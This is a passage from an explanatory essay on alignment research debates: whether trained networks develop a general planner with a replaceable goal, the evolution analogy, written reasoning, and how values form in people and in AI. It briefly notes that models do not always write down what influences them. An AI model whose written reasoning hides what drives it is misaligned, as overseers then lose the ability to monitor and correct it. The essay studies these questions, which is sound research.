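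He also doubts that gradient descent favours short descriptions at all. The usual account is that it favours small weights, which is a different kind of simplicity. He argues in a comment on Wentworth's post that if networks found very compact solutions, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. As of 2022, they could roughly halve it before its performance collapsed.

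Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that free directions in a network needn't correspond to weights that one can delete. For example, if a network uses only the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing, so one of the two independent directions is free. But removing either weight breaks the network unless the other is adjusted. Bushnaq also had unpublished mathematics suggesting that networks with fewer independent features occupy a larger region of the possible settings, which would bring the two kinds of simplicity closer together. Vendrov said that this could change his mind.

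After reading Wentworth's post, Vendrov said he now found it substantially more likely that networks would learn something like A*. He called the existence of general methods for producing heuristics, such as relaxing a problem, a strong argument. He accepted that recursion strengthens the case, but only for recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly. He had already allowed that search might work better in settings with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. He still rejected the argument from compactness.

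Part of this dispute is about the word "search". Vendrov reserves it for processes that evaluate a number of candidates, so he doesn't think a person who considers a few dozen possibilities is searching much. A network could plan for many goals without searching in this sense, and that would be enough for the extension claim, which uses Wentworth's looser definition.

### Whether specialists win

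The commenter who raised the chess program Stockfish made a stronger objection. He argued that specialised heuristics multiply a system's speed instead of adding a little to it, so training should push systems towards specialisation. Suppose a program looks 20 moves ahead. With a general heuristic that leaves three moves to consider at each step, it must examine about 3.5 billion sequences. A specialised heuristic that leaves two moves cuts this to about a million, making the program more than 3,000 times faster.

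Others in the discussion replied that a system that specialised wouldn't be the general kind of AI that worries them, and that large networks trained on diverse data do find techniques that work outside that data. The commenter agreed that training can select for generality but thought the resulting system would still be much better at some tasks than others. He said that people are general but climb mountains far better than they play Go.

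Nobody in this discussion ran an experiment, and both sides could be partly right. A network might have a general planner that depends on many specialised heuristics. It would work towards a new goal if given one, but poorly for a while, much like a person who changes occupation. One commenter suggested that engineers who could find such a planner and read its goal would benefit even if they couldn't replace the goal, because they could restart training and steer it towards a better one.

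### Evolution and a lifetime of learning

Evolution shaped the human genome over millions of years, and each adult's brain then learned for a few decades. Gradient descent has no obvious counterpart to this division because it sets a network's weights directly.

The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, from which a body has to grow a brain with something like 100 trillion connections. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Vendrov therefore thinks evolution, unlike gradient descent, had a reason to favour compact designs. If people's planner is innate, this difference weakens the inference from humans to networks, because it adds a cause that applies only to evolved creatures. The difference matters less if people acquire the planner by learning, since what a person learns doesn't have to fit into the genome.

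Researchers disagree about how much of human generality is innate. Another of Pope's posts, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, disputes the views of Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. According to a reader's summary, Yudkowsky thinks evolution specialised people for the tasks that mattered to their ancestors, while Pope emphasises the learning process that evolution gave them.

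Pope thinks evolution is a bad guide to AI because so much of what animals learned was lost when they died. He supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Without culture, all of that learning disappears with the animal, and only a slight change in the genes survives. He estimates that if culture preserves just one part in 10,000 of the learning, it still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, human abilities grew rapidly because culture reduced the loss between generations. AI developers have no such loss to fix, since they put most of their computing into one large training run and keep the result.

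Other writers reach similar conclusions. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that deep learning lacks the properties that led natural selection to produce a mind with aims of its own. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* acknowledges that developers who automatically try many settings and keep the best are doing something a little like evolution, but argues that the analogy still fails if people design most of the learning algorithm inside that process and can understand it.

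Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, disputed Pope's historical account in 2023. He pointed out that animals also pass on some of what they learn through teaching and imitation, so evolution can't have left that opportunity unused until humans appeared. He suggested that culture may have been a new search process running across many brains at once, and that nobody understands what happened well enough to say whether AI could go through something similar.

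If culture produced most of people's versatility, their success at unusual tasks is weaker evidence for a powerful planner in each brain. Vendrov takes this view and thinks people outdo other species mainly because they can accumulate knowledge and coordinate. A commenter on his post objected that people can build steam engines without first being bred for it over generations, and that a bundle of heuristics couldn't. But engineers start with what earlier engineers wrote down, and a network trained on the same writings could acquire much of their versatility without acquiring a planner.

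### Loops, memory and drives

A brain can send activity through the same circuits repeatedly. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes information once through a fixed stack of layers for each word or piece of a word. *Searching for Search* points out that a transformer that needs the same subroutine in ten layers has to learn it ten times. This counted against the extension claim when Vendrov and Wentworth discussed it in 2022.

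Long written reasoning has since removed much of this obstacle. Each token that a model writes becomes part of its input, so the same weights run again on their earlier output. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can take up to a million steps in sequence, compared with 100 if it answers with a single token. It can also write down a subgoal and work on that, which is the recursion Wentworth had in mind. Written reasoning therefore strengthens the inference from people to trained models.

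But it may also change where the goal is. In the experiment where models switched from profit to cutting emissions, the researchers edited the models' written instructions. If a model plans mostly in its written reasoning, its current goal may be in the text too, and engineers might find no separate goal inside the network to replace. They could easily edit the text, but models don't always write down what influences them.

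People can keep only a few things in mind at once, which forces them to plan in stages and reuse the methods they have. A large network can take in a long document at once and has hundreds of billions of weights for storing specialised answers, so it has less need for a general method. This weakens the inference from human cognition to general-purpose search in trained networks. The effect of energy limits is harder to assess, because they may have favoured compact general machinery in the brain but also give people a reason to use stored answers instead of working things out.

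People also have built-in drives, such as hunger, fear and the desire for company, which reward them throughout their lives. A network trained only to predict text has nothing similar, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good results, usually stops when training ends. These drives may cause some of the entanglement between people's goals and skills, in which case a network's goals might be easier to separate from its skills. But drives may also be why people need a planner, since someone who gets hungry every day in changing circumstances has to find food in many ways. A network without such drives may therefore be less likely to develop a planner, but easier to retarget if it does.

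### Learning from people who had goals

Language models learn from text written by people who were trying to achieve something, such as letters asking for refunds, minutes of meetings, repair guides and arguments about what to do next. A network can predict the next sentence of a letter better if it keeps track of what the writer wants and what she would try if her first request failed. It could therefore acquire something like a human planner by copying people, even if learning systems have no general tendency to develop one.

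This makes the extension claim more likely for language models. In the invented example, it raises the 20% chance that a network has a planner when there is no shared cause. If that figure were 50%, the bottom row of the table would end at 59% instead of 38%, although the probability of a shared cause would still be 30%. This also means that a planner in a language model would be weak evidence for Wentworth's general theory, because it would not be independent of the human evidence.

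Text is an incomplete record of planning. People usually write down the plan they settled on and leave out the options they dropped without noticing, so a network trained on text might learn what good plans look like without learning how to find them.

The game-playing program AlphaZero roughly illustrates the problem. It combines a network that proposes moves with a search through tens of thousands of positions, and the network is trained to match the search's results. In the comments on Vendrov's post, Vendrov was unsure whether the network itself searches when it plays without that separate search, but expected that it does not. Another commenter thought it definitely does.

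### People as evidence about how values form

In 2022, Pope and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued that people are the best available evidence about how a mind comes to value things. Their example was building an AI that cares about diamonds, which researchers had approached by imagining an idealised agent with enormous computing power and asking how it might recognise a diamond. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already care about diamonds, so some real process in the brain produces that concern, and researchers could find out how it works. There is no guarantee that such a process exists for the imagined agent. Turner and Pope also expect the first general AI systems to form values through a process much closer to human learning than to anything in the idealised model.

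Critics doubted that what holds for people would carry over to trained AI systems. One said that nobody values diamonds for their chemistry, and that marketing had taught people to want them as a symbol of wealth. Another argued that people may treat each other decently only because they have roughly equal power, and cited how people treat animals. One reply was that some people do care about animals, and that researchers can't know whether a mechanism will work in a more powerful mind until they know what the mechanism is. By analogy, no bird can lift a ton, but the principles of bird flight also apply to cargo planes. Another critic compared human values to nuclear energy before reactors, a huge resource that nobody yet knew how to use.

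Turner and Pope's argument is about where goals come from, while Wentworth's is about what a mind does with a goal once it has one. Shard theory, which Pope helped develop and discussed in an interview with Filan (2023), covers both questions. It compares AI training with human learning within a lifetime and suggests that both may produce a collection of desires triggered by particular situations. This looks like Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness, which Wentworth thought one could probably rule out for trained AI systems because an explicit search process with a simple objective would be far more compact.

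Researchers can therefore start from people and reach opposite conclusions about networks. Those who focus on how readily people take on new tasks will expect a planner with a replaceable goal, while those who focus on how old rewards keep attracting people's attention will expect many competing desires and no single goal to replace. Even Pope says, in a footnote to his essay on evolution, that he doesn't think human learning within a lifetime is "that informative", only much more informative than evolution.
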